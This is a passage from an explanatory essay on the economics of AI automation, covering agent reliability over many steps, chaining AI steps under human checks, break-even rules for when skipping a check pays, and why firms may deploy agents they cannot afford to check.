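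However, "automated" overstates what these scores measure. Suppose a model drafts the shop owner's emails to suppliers and halves the time she spends on them. The task is exposed, but she still reads every draft and decides what to offer. An exposure score doesn't show whether the model will replace her, help her or let her handle twice as many disputes. The Bulwark itself contrasts the study with more reassuring research on AI's actual effects on European workers.

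Adding up exposed tasks can also make a job look safer than it is. In Frey and Osborne's example, electric street lighting made the lamplighter's whole routine unnecessary. A task-by-task assessment would have rated the job as safe, because nobody had built a robot that could carry a ladder and climb a lamppost.

Exposure scores also go out of date with each generation of models. Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Effort*, tested 23 language models on eight small tasks that economists use in experiments to measure human effort, such as adding numbers and transcribing distorted text. Google's Gemini Pro improved by 22 percentage points between versions 2.5 and 3.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5 by 21 points between its first version and 5.4. An exposure score from 2023 is therefore based on the models of that year and a guess about what software would be built around them.

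### Whether the machine is cheaper

A machine that can do a task may still be too expensive to use. The standard way to analyse this is the task model. *The Race between Man and Machine* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2018) uses it to study how new technology affects jobs and wages. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) traces the approach to work by Joseph Zeira and by Autor, Levy and Murnane, among others.

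In its simplest form, a firm gives a task to a machine if the machine's cost per unit of output is no higher than the worker's. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, use this condition, which one can write as

r / m ≤ w / h

where r is the cost of running the machine for an hour, m is how much it produces in that hour, w is the worker's hourly wage and h is how much she produces. A slow machine can satisfy the condition if it is cheap enough. It doesn't have to do everything the worker did, either. Autor and colleagues mention cash machines, which took over much of bank tellers' work although they can't verify a signature or make polite conversation.

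In the experiment by Belotti and colleagues, GPT-5.4 made 20 attempts at each of the eight tasks and got 82.5% right, an average of 16.5 correct answers per task. Belotti and colleagues assume that a person earns 25 cents for each correct answer, which they consider a conservative estimate of pay in online experiments. At that rate, the model's correct answers would earn $4.13 per task. They report a net gain of $3.92 after paying for the model, so the 20 attempts must have cost about 21 cents, or roughly 1.2 cents per correct answer. The model would still have cost less than the person at almost twenty times that price.

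A smaller model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, got 78% right for about 3 cents per 20 attempts, or a fifth of a cent per correct answer. It easily beats GPT-5.4 on the cost condition. But someone limited to 20 attempts would still earn slightly more with GPT-5.4, because one extra correct answer is worth more than the whole saving.

Accuracy differed greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. Across all 23 models, it was 100% for adding three numbers but only 27% for counting the zeros in a table of 150 digits. Counting zeros is a routine task that a very short conventional program would do perfectly. The models had to work from an image and could write only a limited amount, so an agent that could run code would probably have done much better. Even so, the result is a good reason to keep the test of written rules, because a task that is trivial for conventional software can be hard for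 a model that learned from examples.

This case is unusually favourable to the machine in one respect, because the experimenters' software marks every answer automatically and the participant loses nothing for a wrong one. The shop owner would have to find her agent's mistakes and pay for them, and the comparison should include both expenses in the cost of using the machine.

Wages can also change once machines start taking tasks. Restrepo's *Automation* describes two opposing effects. Automation raises the economy's productivity by lowering costs, but it also displaces workers from the tasks machines take over. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that firms create new tasks in which people have the advantage. If displaced workers accept lower pay, a person may again be cheaper than the machine for some jobs. This is one reason a list of tasks machines can do is a poor forecast of how many people will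 have work.

### Where the data will come from

Farboodi and colleagues add an earlier link to this chain. Machines need data to become good enough to meet the cost condition, and much of the most useful data is a by-product of doing the work. For example, robotaxi companies collect data from each trip, and a law firm's old cases can train a model to handle new ones. This data improves the machines, which then do more of the work.

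In the basic model of Farboodi and colleagues, a fixed amount of machinery and a fixed number of workers divide up a continuous range of tasks. A machine's productivity at a task is proportional to D^η, where D is the data accumulated on that task and η (eta) is a number between 0 and 1 that determines how quickly the benefit of extra data shrinks. They set η at 0.2 in their numerical examples, so doubling a machine's productivity takes 32 times as much data. The shop has 7.5 times as many refund claims (300) as supplier disputes (40), but if data were the only difference between the jobs, the machine would be only about 50% more productive at refunds.

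If tasks are not too easy to substitute for one another, machines in this model eventually take over all of them. But the share of tasks that people do falls only as a power law, meaning in proportion to time raised to a fixed negative power. The reasoning goes roughly as follows, with η at 0.2:

1. Each task's data grows by the amount produced, and production rises with D^0.2. Solving for D shows that data grows as time to the power 1.25.
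2. Machine productivity is proportional to D^0.2, so it grows as time to the power 0.25, which is the fourth root of time.
3. At the borderline between machine tasks and human tasks, both cost the same, and the economy produces about the same amount of each. As machines get more productive, workers can match them only by crowding into fewer tasks. The human share therefore shrinks in proportion as machine productivity grows.

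The share of tasks people do eventually becomes proportional to one over the fourth root of time, so it halves each time the number of years since the process began grows 16-fold. If people did 4% of tasks after ten years, and the economy had already settled onto this curve, they would still do 2% after 160 years and 1% after 2,560. By then machines could do the remaining tasks, but they would still cost more than people.

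In one of Farboodi and colleagues' simulations, automation looks almost sudden on a long timescale and slows only once machines do about 95% of tasks. That slowdown would come too late to help workers whose tasks are among the first 95%.

How fast the human share falls depends heavily on η. The general exponent is η/(1 − η), so at η = 0.5 the share would halve each time the elapsed time doubled, rather than each time it grew 16-fold. Farboodi and colleagues base the form of their formula on findings that a language model's errors fall predictably as its training data grows. They need a further assumption, which they call "substantial", to get from errors to economic productivity.

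Two other assumptions matter at least as much. The derivation treats each task's data as useless for every other task, which is plainly untrue of language models. The shop's agent can understand a complaint about a broken lamp even though the shop never trained it on one. When Farboodi and colleagues let data help with other tasks, directly or through a chain of related ones, machines eventually take over every task, no matter how easily one task can substitute for another. Without such sharing, automation can stall if tasks are very easy to substitute and differ enough in how well machines learn them. Machinery then concentrates on the tasks that already have plenty of data, and the others never catch up.

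The assumption of fixed machinery is harder to accept. Farboodi and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year. When they allow machinery to accumulate, their model produces explosive growth within a finite time, and the proof of the slow tail no longer applies. The power law suggests that a shortage of data alone could make the last tasks very slow to automate. The paper dates from June 2026, so nobody can yet compare its forecast with what happened.

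The account of why some tasks produce data slowly is more useful for assessing a single task. A long job may yield only one success or failure at the end, and a machine learns little from a result that is hard to verify. Where machines can't do a task at all, companies have to buy examples, and AI firms already hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to make them. Farboodi and colleagues expect this to be a temporary "cold start" problem. That seems plausible for work that many people do in similar ways, but less so for a dispute that depends on what a shop owner told a supplier over the phone.

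### Barriers in the task and barriers in the tools

The need for written rules was a limit of the technology. Making left turns and reading bad handwriting are no simpler than they were in 2003, but machines can now do both because engineers found another way to build them. For the same reason, machines can now do most of what Frey and Osborne called social and creative intelligence, at least where the work consists of text. High prices are also a limit of the technology, and they can disappear without any change in the task.

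Better technology only partly solves the problem of clutter. Robots have become better at handling assorted objects, but much of the progress in warehouses came from rearranging the building. A firm can rearrange its own shelves, but it can't reasonably do the same to its customers' kitchens. Scarce data is also only partly fixable. A developer can borrow examples from related work or pay people to produce more, but some situations are rare however good the technology gets.

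One way to tell the two kinds of barrier apart is to ask whether the difficulty would remain if the machine had perfect skill. A left turn would be easy for a perfect driver, but a machine that negotiated perfectly would still lack information about how much money the shop owner would give up to have her kettles before the holidays. Some customers would also still want to deal with a person, as Frey and Osborne expect for long-standing business relationships.

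Polanyi's paradox remains in a different form. Machine learning removed the need to explain how to do a task, but somebody still has to specify what counts as doing it well, or provide examples that show it. In Go, the score defines success. In 2013, Frey and Osborne wrote that the main obstacle to automating creative work was stating people's values clearly enough. Ten years later, they were still asking what a machine should optimise for if the goal is something entirely new. The shop owner's dispute with her supplier poses the same problem.

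## Working out reliability over many steps

A machine can be good enough and cheap enough at every step of a job and still be a poor choice for doing the whole job alone. If the job succeeds only when every step does, and each step fails independently of the others, the chance of success is

P = p^n

where p is the success rate at a single step and n is the number of steps.

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
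|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right would therefore fail at almost two in three jobs of 100 steps.

The same formula has a more cheerful side, which *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) develops. An agent has an even chance of finishing a job of ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is about 69 steps at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. On a test made up of short questions, that improvement would look like less than one percentage point, and a buyer might conclude that progress had stalled. Meanwhile, the jobs the agent could manage would have become ten times longer. (Time horizons, which testers report for agents, measure length in human working time instead of steps.)

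The formula is hard to test. *Less Is More* (2026) tested chatbots on questions about program code. An agent built on Qwen 72B, an openly available model, took 4.8 steps on average and got 25% of the answers right, compared with 58% for a simpler approach using the same model. The paper notes that 90% accuracy per step would give about 59% overall, and considers this consistent with the gap. The fit is loose, since 25% implies a step accuracy of only about 75%. The paper also acknowledges that it didn't isolate compounding from other causes. For example, the agent sometimes kept calling tools without getting closer to an answer, or found the right answer and then garbled it.

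### When agents repair their mistakes

The formula treats every error as final, so it underestimates the success rate of an agent that notices and repairs some of its mistakes. If the agent repairs a fraction r of its errors before they do damage, the failure rate per step falls from 1 − p to (1 − p)(1 − r). For an agent that is right 99% of the time, repairing half its errors raises the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 61%, and repairing nine in ten raises it to 90%.

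Small models seem to be unreliable over many steps. *ReflectPO* (2026) ran Qwen3-8B through two tests of multi-turn tool use and had a stronger model mark its errors. Errors appeared in 79% of runs on one test and 96% on the other. The model later corrected only about 19% of its faulty steps. Companies sell agents built on much larger models, so these results are a poor guide to what the best agents can do.

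Better models alone may not solve the problem. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a comparison of three models that tried to correct their own errors without outside help. The weakest, GPT-3.5, answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 27% of its mistakes, while the strongest answered 94% correctly but fixed only 17%. One proposed explanation is that a stronger model makes fewer mistakes, but those it does make are harder for it to detect. The comparison covered only three models, one of them from 2022, so this explanation is only a hypothesis.

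Evidence from outside the model helps much more. A failing test shows that something is wrong even when the coding agent that ran it hadn't detected a mistake. Claude worked for 11 days on its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and any current model would very likely make errors in that much work. Proof-checking software rejects invalid steps, which probably explains much of how Claude could work for so long.

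*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes error correction further. If each step has a 99% chance of being right, the chance of getting a million right in a row has more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. The researchers split the work into the smallest possible pieces, had a model work on one piece at a time, and corrected errors as they went. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) also challenges the pessimistic view, with a sequence of 196 tool calls that computes MD5, a standard digital fingerprint of a file. Each call depends on earlier ones, and a single wrong bit makes the answer wrong. The researchers made the arithmetic reliable by comparing repeated attempts at each small operation.

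Repeating each step and taking a majority vote can make a long job much more reliable. Suppose three independent attempts vote on every step, and each is right 99% of the time. The majority will be wrong about three times in 10,000, so a 100-step job will succeed about 97% of the time. But voting works best when each step has a definite right answer, as in computing an MD5 hash, and is much less useful for judgments such as how firmly to answer an annoyed supplier.

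Errors also matter less if they don't spread. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026), a factory robot inserted and soldered motor cables 324 times over about five hours, and two of the insertions failed. A robot with that failure rate would have a 13% chance of getting all 324 right. But neither failure affected later cables, and an operator caught both during routine inspection. Each took about 47 seconds to fix, so the two repairs added about 0.5% to the production time.

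### When errors share a cause

Errors often aren't independent. For example, an agent that misreads a refund policy at the first step may get every later step wrong as a result. For a given overall error rate, this clustering increases the share of jobs completed without errors, because errors that might have been spread across several jobs fall in one.

However, these remedies are less effective when errors share a cause. If three copies of a model all misread the policy in the same way, they will vote unanimously for the wrong answer. Retrying may not help either. Suppose an agent always gets nine kinds of claim right and always gets a tenth kind wrong, and all ten are equally common. Its success rate is 90%, but using that rate to estimate an average of 1.1 attempts per claim would be wrong, because the agent will never get the tenth kind right, however many times it tries.

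One error can also cause another. A language model bases each step on the text so far, including its own mistakes, so a wrong figure early on can make later steps wrong too. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* cites this tendency, along with evidence that models do worse as their context gets longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* likewise found that step accuracy doesn't stay constant over a long task. Testing single steps from a clean start can therefore overestimate how reliable a model will be over many steps. If accuracy fell evenly from 99% at the first step to 95% at the hundredth, the chance of 100 correct steps would be about 5%, compared with 37% at a constant 99%.

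An error in a shared history can affect unrelated decisions. Developers can limit how far errors spread by giving each part of a job its own context. *The Horizon Gap* describes a planning method that separates contexts for this reason.

### The O-ring theory of production

Economists were multiplying success rates long before language models existed. In 1993 Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring theory of production, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The theory multiplies the qualities of the tasks together, so one bad task can ruin otherwise excellent work. Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates this with a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

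When the qualities of workers' tasks multiply, good workers contribute most alongside other good workers. Suppose four people work in pairs, two at a quality of 0.9 and two at 0.5. Pairing like with like gives a total output of 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06, while two mixed pairs produce only 0.90. Kremer's theory uses this to explain why highly paid workers cluster in the same firms. The newsletter Empiricrafting finds the fit less convincing as the theory moves from tasks to firms and then to whole countries.

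*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) adds machines to the theory. In its model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task at a given quality, she can spend more time on the others. In EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans gives the example of a manager who spends less time on scheduling.

Suppose a worker has three tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of her day she spends on it. A day's output would be worth $1,000 if all three tasks were done perfectly. Each machine costs $300 a day and can do any one of the tasks at a quality of 0.9.

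| Machines | How she spends her day | Value of output | Value after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A third on each task | $37 | $37 |
| One | Half on each of two tasks | $225 | −$75 |
| Two | All of it on one task | $810 | $210 |
| Three | She does none of the tasks | $729 | −$171 |

Gans and Goldfarb find that firms may need to automate tasks in bundles, even when machines improve smoothly, because buying one machine can lose money when buying two would be worthwhile. A firm that tried one machine at a time might wrongly conclude that automation was unprofitable.

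The worker's last task also becomes more valuable. Doing it half as well would now cost the firm $405 a day, compared with about $19 for one task at the start. This is why Gans and Goldfarb argue that workers' income can rise when machines take over part of a job. They also argue that exposure scores, which add up the risk to each task separately, overstate how many workers machines will displace when tasks depend on each other. In this example, two thirds of the tasks go to machines, but the firm wouldn't want to replace the worker even if the third machine were free.

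### One check at the end of a chain

Demirer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the order of the steps. In their model, a step is *manual* if a person does it alone, *augmented* if AI does it and a person checks the result, and *automated* if AI does it and passes the result straight to another AI step. So the last step in a chain of AI steps is augmented, and the ones before it are automated.

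If the worker finds that a chain has failed, she runs it again until it succeeds. A chain that succeeds with probability P takes 1/P attempts on average, so the expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

where t is the time needed to prompt and check the last step once, and each q is AI's success rate at one step. Adding a step to the chain doesn't change t, but it lowers the chance of success. Demirer and colleagues accept that longer chains may take longer to check. They argue that a longer chain can still save time if the extra checking costs less than doing the added step separately.

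This can overturn the logic of comparative advantage, in which each step goes to the worker or the AI, whichever does it more efficiently. The paper's main example has three steps, with times shown here in minutes.

| Step | Time by hand | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's success rate | Cheaper on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | By hand (25 against 26.3) |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | By hand (6 against 11.7) |
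| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | AI (4.4 against 8) |

Assigning each step separately takes 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes. Chaining all three takes 4 / (0.95 × 0.30 × 0.90) = 15.6 minutes, even though AI is bad at the second step and only about one attempt in four at the whole chain succeeds. AI does the first step reliably, and the worker saves a lot of time by neither doing nor checking it. But she can leave it unchecked only if the chain continues through the second step to the check at the end.

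The example generously assumes that a four-minute check at the end will catch any mistake from the first step, even though prompting and checking that step on its own takes 25 minutes. This is reasonable if a mistake makes a program crash, but much less so if a wrong sales figure produces a neat, convincing report.

The order of the steps also matters. In another example, AI does two steps fairly well and two badly, and none of them is worth giving to AI on its own. If the steps AI does well alternate with the others, the worker does everything by hand in 28 minutes, but if those two steps come first, she can chain them and finish in about 24. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues contrast lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does research, slides and examples in one block of preparation, while a tutor does similar work between rounds of questions with a student.

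As AI improves, the time it saves can grow unevenly. Demirer and colleagues give an example of a two-step job that takes 14 minutes by hand, with AI quality measured on a scale up to 1. Below 0.5, the worker doesn't use AI. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, she uses it only for the easier step, and the total time falls gradually to a little over 10 minutes. Above that, chaining both steps becomes faster, and the time drops quickly towards 4 minutes. A firm in that position could see modest benefits from several generations of models and then suddenly have good reason to reorganise the work.

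### Testing the chaining model

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues needed to know which steps AI could speed up, which ones people used it for, and the order of the steps. They combined Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores with Anthropic data that match millions of Claude conversations to tasks in O*NET. O*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they asked a language model, GPT-5-mini, to put each occupation's tasks in the most reasonable order.

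They also used the Process Classification Framework (PCF), in which practitioners list the steps of business processes in order. It provided 13,482 steps in 525 groups of processes. The PCF has no data on AI, so they gave each step the labels of the most similar O*NET task, where they could find one. This lost a lot of information, leaving only 4% of the steps with a label for actual AI use, compared with 13% in O*NET.

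| Prediction | Result in O*NET | Result in the PCF |
|---|---|---|
| AI does steps in consecutive runs | Average run of 1.45 steps, longer than in random rearrangements | Average run of 1.16 steps, also longer than in random rearrangements |
| AI is more likely to do a step if it does the neighbouring one | 4 to 6 percentage points more likely with controls; almost no effect two steps away | Too few similar steps to test |
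| AI does less where the steps suited to it are scattered | No clear effect | For each standard deviation of extra scatter, AI's share of steps is 0.26 to 0.35 standard deviations lower |

The second test compared similar tasks in different occupations. The effect of an immediate neighbour was about 11 percentage points before controlling for the type of work, and 4 to 6 points after. So roughly half of the effect came from differences between kinds of work, but the rest is still fairly large given that AI does only 13% of tasks overall.

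The evidence on scattered steps is weaker. The February 2026 version of the paper found a statistically significant effect in O*NET, but the October version didn't. The earlier analysis used a broad definition of exposed tasks to measure how scattered they were, but a narrower one to control for their number. Some of the apparent effect of scatter may therefore have come from the number of exposed tasks. Demirer and colleagues suggest that the effect is easier to detect in the PCF because people recorded the order of its steps.

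These results support the idea that AI use clusters, but they give little information about whether long chains work. An average run of 1.45 steps means that at least 55% of runs contain only one step, and in this model a person always checks a lone AI step. The Claude data also don't establish that people skip checks between neighbouring steps. Someone who has Claude open for one part of a job may keep using it for the next part and check both. Demirer and colleagues describe their findings as associations, not causal effects.

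### A worked case

A simplified job shows when a chain saves time. Suppose the shop owner prepares a monthly stock report in five steps, each of which takes 10 minutes by hand. Prompting an agent and checking its result takes 6 minutes, whether she checks one step or the finished report. The agent has the same success rate, p, at every step. The expected human time is then:

- 50 minutes if she does everything by hand
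- 30/p minutes if the agent does every step and she checks each one
- 6/p^5 minutes if the agent does all five steps as one chain

Checking each step is faster than working by hand once p rises above 0.60, and running the full chain becomes the fastest of the three at about 0.67. At p = 0.9, the full chain takes her about 10 minutes, compared with 33 if she checks every step.

For a similar job with 20 steps, the full chain becomes faster than step-by-step checking only at about p = 0.85. At lower success rates, it can be extremely slow. The table gives the expected human time in minutes, including the best way to split the 20 steps into shorter chains.

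| p | 5 steps, each checked | 5 steps, one chain | 20 steps, each checked | 20 steps, one chain | 20 steps, best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 50 | 77 | 200 | 164,000 | 167 (ten chains of 2) |
| 0.70 | 43 | 36 | 171 | 7,520 | 117 (six chains of 3 and one of 2) |
| 0.80 | 38 | 18 | 150 | 520 | 73 (five chains of 4) |
| 0.90 | 33 | 10 | 133 | 49 | 34 (two chains of 10) |
| 0.99 | 30 | 6 | 121 | 7 | 7 (one chain of 20) |

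Splitting the job often works much better than either checking every step or checking only at the end. It can make AI worth using even when AI wouldn't save time on any single step. At p = 0.57, for example, an augmented step takes 10.5 minutes, longer than by hand, but a chain of two takes about 18.5 minutes, compared with 20 by hand.

In a long job, the ideal chain has about −1/ln p steps, which is 9 or 10 steps at p = 0.9 and about 100 at p = 0.99. In each case, the chain succeeds only about 37% of the time. The ideal length has such a high failure rate because the calculation assumes that a failed attempt does no harm beyond wasting six minutes.

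### Where the calculation breaks down

The calculation assumes that the owner's checks are perfect, that failed attempts do no harm, and that each new attempt has the same chance of success regardless of what went wrong before.

Small departures from these assumptions can change the result. Suppose p is 0.9. If the owner's final check catches only four in five bad reports, about 12% of the reports she accepts from the five-step chain will be wrong. If instead her checks are perfect but each failed chain leaves a mess, there will be about 0.7 failures for every success. She would then do better to check every step before it takes effect if each failure takes more than about 33 minutes to clean up.

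Refund claims come fairly close to meeting the assumptions, because the owner can check most of the facts quickly and reverse a mistaken payment.

Supplier disputes don't meet either assumption. Suppose the agent settles the dispute over the kettles for a 10% discount. The owner can check that the supplier agreed to 10%, but she can't see whether it would have agreed to 20%. A mistake in an early email may also leave no sign in the final agreement. If the agent never mentioned the cracked lids, the agreement may look good to anyone who hasn't read the emails.

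Delegating more of the work could make the checks worse. In the longer-run version of Demirer and colleagues' model, a firm can redesign jobs so that a worker needs only the skill to check the end of a chain. This saves on wages, but a person who has never negotiated with a supplier may not recognise a bad deal.

The other problem is that a failed negotiation is hard to retry. After a bad concession, the next attempt starts from a weaker position and is less likely to succeed. Even a harmless-looking first offer gives the supplier an idea of what the shop will accept.

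The owner could prevent some of this damage by reading each email before the agent sends it. But that would make every email an augmented step, and she would lose the time that a chain saves.

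## Working out the cost of accuracy and checking

If the shop owner stops checking her agent's work to save time, a mistake will sooner or later cost her money. Whether the time saved is worth it depends on how often the agent is wrong, how much a mistake costs, and how long it takes to find one.

### When it pays to skip the check

Suppose the owner takes four minutes to check a refund and values that time at $5. A wrong refund costs her $100. Checking 100 refunds costs $500, as much as five wrong refunds, so skipping the check saves money when fewer than 5% of refunds are wrong. If an error costs $10,000, as a careless promise to a supplier might, skipping a $5 check saves money only when fewer than 0.05% of results (one in 2,000) are wrong.

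More generally, skipping pays when

e < c / (k × L)

where e is the share of results that are wrong, c is the cost of a check, k is the share of errors the check catches, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. The figures above assume a perfect check. If the owner catches only 80% of wrong refunds, the threshold rises from 5% to 6.25%, because a worse check is less worth paying for. If putting right an error she has caught also costs $20, each catch saves only $80, and the threshold rises to about 7.8%.

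Checking a supplier dispute takes longer. If she needs an hour to read forty emails, the check costs $75 at the same rate, and skipping it saves money if fewer than 0.75% of disputes go wrong. So an agent with a 1% error rate at both jobs could reasonably run unchecked on refunds but not on disputes.

The loss is often the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and the agent's running cost is no guide to it. Liu and Li (2026) point out in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* that deleting data or writing a wrong entry uses very little text but can do disproportionate harm.

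An average error rate can also obscure a group of cases worth checking. Suppose 3% of 1,000 refunds are wrong, and checking them all would cost more than it saves. Suppose also that 100 of the claims came without a photograph, and that 21% of those refunds are wrong, compared with 1% of the rest. Checking only those 100 would cost $500 and prevent $2,100 in losses.

### How many cases it takes to know the error rate

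To use the rule, the owner needs to know the error rate, which she can only estimate. If the true rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n cases is (1 − e)^n. At a 5% error rate, 59 correct results in a row would happen slightly less than 5% of the time. About 60 cases without an error therefore support the claim "under 5%" at 95% confidence. Supporting "under 0.05%" takes about 6,000 cases without an error. If the sample contains one error, the required sample sizes rise to about 93 and 9,500.

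If the shop's agent had handled all 300 of its past refund claims without a mistake, the owner could be fairly confident that its error rate was under 1%, well below her threshold. A perfect record on her 40 supplier disputes would only let her be that confident that the error rate was under 7%. To be as confident that it was under 0.75%, she would have to read about 400 disputes without finding an error, which would take 400 hours. The tasks that need the most evidence, because their errors are expensive, often have the fewest cases to check.

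These sums assume that she recognises every error and that future cases resemble past ones, and neither assumption is safe. Customers can change their behaviour, and if the developer replaces the underlying model, the old record comes from a different agent.

### Why the last gains in accuracy cost most

A firm can also pay to make the machine more accurate. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) treats accuracy as something a firm buys until the next improvement costs more than the wages it saves. Depending on where that point falls, the firm automates a task fully, partly or not at all.

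Their estimates cover computer vision, the kind of AI that interprets images, because researchers have good data there on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula that predicts how a model's errors fall as it gets more data, more training or more parameters. To fit one, Li and colleagues trained an image-recognition model in 80 different settings. In their formula, the model's error is roughly a sum of terms such as

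β / T^b

where T is the number of training steps and β and b are constants. For a choice between two categories, b is 0.40. Halving this part of the error therefore takes 5.7 times as much training, and cutting it to a tenth takes more than 300 times as much.

They measure a task's complexity by its entropy, which is the amount of uncertainty someone has to remove to complete it. One can count entropy in yes-or-no questions. Deciding whether a part is faulty takes one question if both answers are equally likely, while identifying an animal from 500 equally likely species takes about nine. The share of a worker's time that AI saves is then

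(H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_required)

up to a maximum of 1. Here H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the AI has done its part, and H_required is what remains when a person does the job to the usual standard. If software narrows 500 species to eight, it leaves three questions out of nine, so it saves a zoologist about two thirds of the work.

This assumes that working time is proportional to uncertainty. Li and colleagues support the assumption with psychology experiments on how quickly people react, read and make simple choices. Inspecting luggage or reading an X-ray takes much longer, so these experiments are weak evidence that the assumption holds for such tasks.

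They compare a small training run with a medium one that has four times the data and about 100 times the computation. The medium run raises the share of labour saved from 80% to 91% for a two-way choice, and from 35% to 75% for a 500-way choice. The two-way choice gained much less because it was already near its ceiling.

### How sharing a system changes the sum

Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks in American jobs. They asked 3,778 people familiar with the work how often employees make mistakes, and used the answers to set the accuracy a machine had to match.

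If each firm builds its own system, AI is worth using only for tasks that account for 10.8% of the pay that goes to visual tasks. Partial automation makes up 8.4 points of this and full automation 2.4. The rest isn't worth automating, mostly because a single firm can't recover the fixed cost of development. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, since most firms are small.

If all the firms in an industry group use one system, the share worth automating rises to 96.7%. If the whole economy uses one system for each task, the share reaches 99.6%, with full automation at 95.8%.

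Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best long-run outcome rather than a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this for firms that build systems alone, but suggest the opposite for shared services, which most companies now use to get their AI. Complex tasks are a partial exception. With one system per industry group, the model fully automates nearly all the visual work of airport security screeners, about 24% of their working time. It automates only about 6% of zoologists' time, and only partially, because telling hundreds of species apart is much harder.

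The hypothetical shop rents a language model whose development costs are spread over a huge number of customers. Thousands of other shops handle refunds for broken goods, so an AI supplier has good reason to pay for high accuracy at that job. It has less reason to pay for a system that knows this owner's history with her kettle supplier, because nobody else has much use for one.

The estimates cover only visual tasks, which account for under 4% of all American pay even in the most favourable case, and the accuracy targets date from a survey in late 2023. A more important limitation for unsupervised work is that the model requires a machine to match the usual human error rate but leaves out the cost of individual errors. A firm can therefore use the model to decide how much accuracy to buy, but would need other evidence to decide how much to spend on finding the remaining mistakes.

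### Tasks that are cheap to do and expensive to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, put checking at the centre of their theory. They give each task two costs. The cost to automate it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to check it depends on people:

checking cost = wage × feedback delay / experience

The feedback delay is the time it takes for events to show whether a result was right. It is a few milliseconds when a programmer's code fails to compile, and years when an investor backs a new company. Experts can check results sooner because they can often foresee how something will turn out, but they are also expensive. If a checker with twice the experience takes half as long but earns three times as much per hour, each check costs 50% more.

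The formula multiplies the wage by the whole delay, which seems odd because a lawyer can review a ten-year contract in an afternoon. Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that the client is paying someone to answer for the outcome until it is known. That makes sense for an engineer who certifies a bridge, but less sense for the shop owner, who mostly wants to know whether she got a reasonable deal. The formula therefore probably exaggerates the cost of checking many tasks whose outcomes are slow to emerge.

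The usual question is whether the machine is cheaper than the worker. The model adds a second question, whether the firm can afford to check the result, and the two answers together give four zones. The names in the table come from Catalini and colleagues, and the examples are illustrative.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe industrial zone: refund claims under a written policy | Runaway risk zone: supplier disputes by email |
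| Expensive to automate | Human artisan zone: mending the shop's leaking roof | Pure tacit zone: winning a supplier's trust over several years |

As AI gets cheaper, tasks move from the bottom row to the top. Catalini and colleagues also expect some tasks to move from left to right, because people learn to check work by doing that work themselves. In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at practice time divided by the rate at which skills fade. If AI takes half the routine work and nothing replaces the lost practice, experience eventually halves, and each check costs twice as much at the same wage.

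Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This fits the prediction that those occupations will run short of competent checkers, but it is evidence about hiring, and whether the shortage will exist in ten years is still a guess.

### Why firms may deploy agents they can't afford to check

Catalini and colleagues predict that, as long as other people bear most of the harm, firms will use agents in the runaway risk zone without checking them, because agents are cheap there.

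This follows from the break-even rule. Suppose a check costs $5 and each error does $10,000 of damage, but the firm loses only $100 of that because the rest falls on customers or strangers. The firm will skip checks whenever fewer than 5% of results are wrong, although counting everyone's losses, checks are worth their cost once more than 0.05% are wrong. If 1% are wrong, then over 1,000 cases the firm saves $5,000 by not checking and loses $1,000 to errors, while other people lose $99,000.

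Competition makes skipping checks harder to resist. A firm that checks every case pays $5 per case, while a rival that checks none pays an average of $1 and can charge less. Buyers who can't tell whether work was checked will tend to choose the cheaper firm. If firms had to pay for more of the harm from errors, they would be willing to spend more on checks.

If the model is right, high checking costs won't necessarily keep unsupervised AI agents out of open settings, even if the agents falter there. High costs may instead lead to many agents whose mistakes nobody has found yet, so the number of agents at work in open settings is poor evidence that they work well.

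Catalini and colleagues offer a theory but don't measure how much unchecked deployment occurs. The evidence from 2025 didn't fit the theory very well, since most agents in Pan and colleagues' survey worked only briefly before a person intervened. Perhaps those firms expected to bear the losses from their own mistakes, or competition hadn't yet had time to push them to check less.

One of the historical examples also fits a different explanation better. In 2021 the property company Zillow closed its house-buying business after its pricing software overvalued homes. Zillow seems to have misjudged its error rate, even though it owned the houses and bore all of the losses itself.

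### Using AI to check AI

The theory depends heavily on the assumption that people do the checking. If one model could check another's work, checking would also get cheaper as computing power grew, and the runaway risk zone might shrink instead of expanding.

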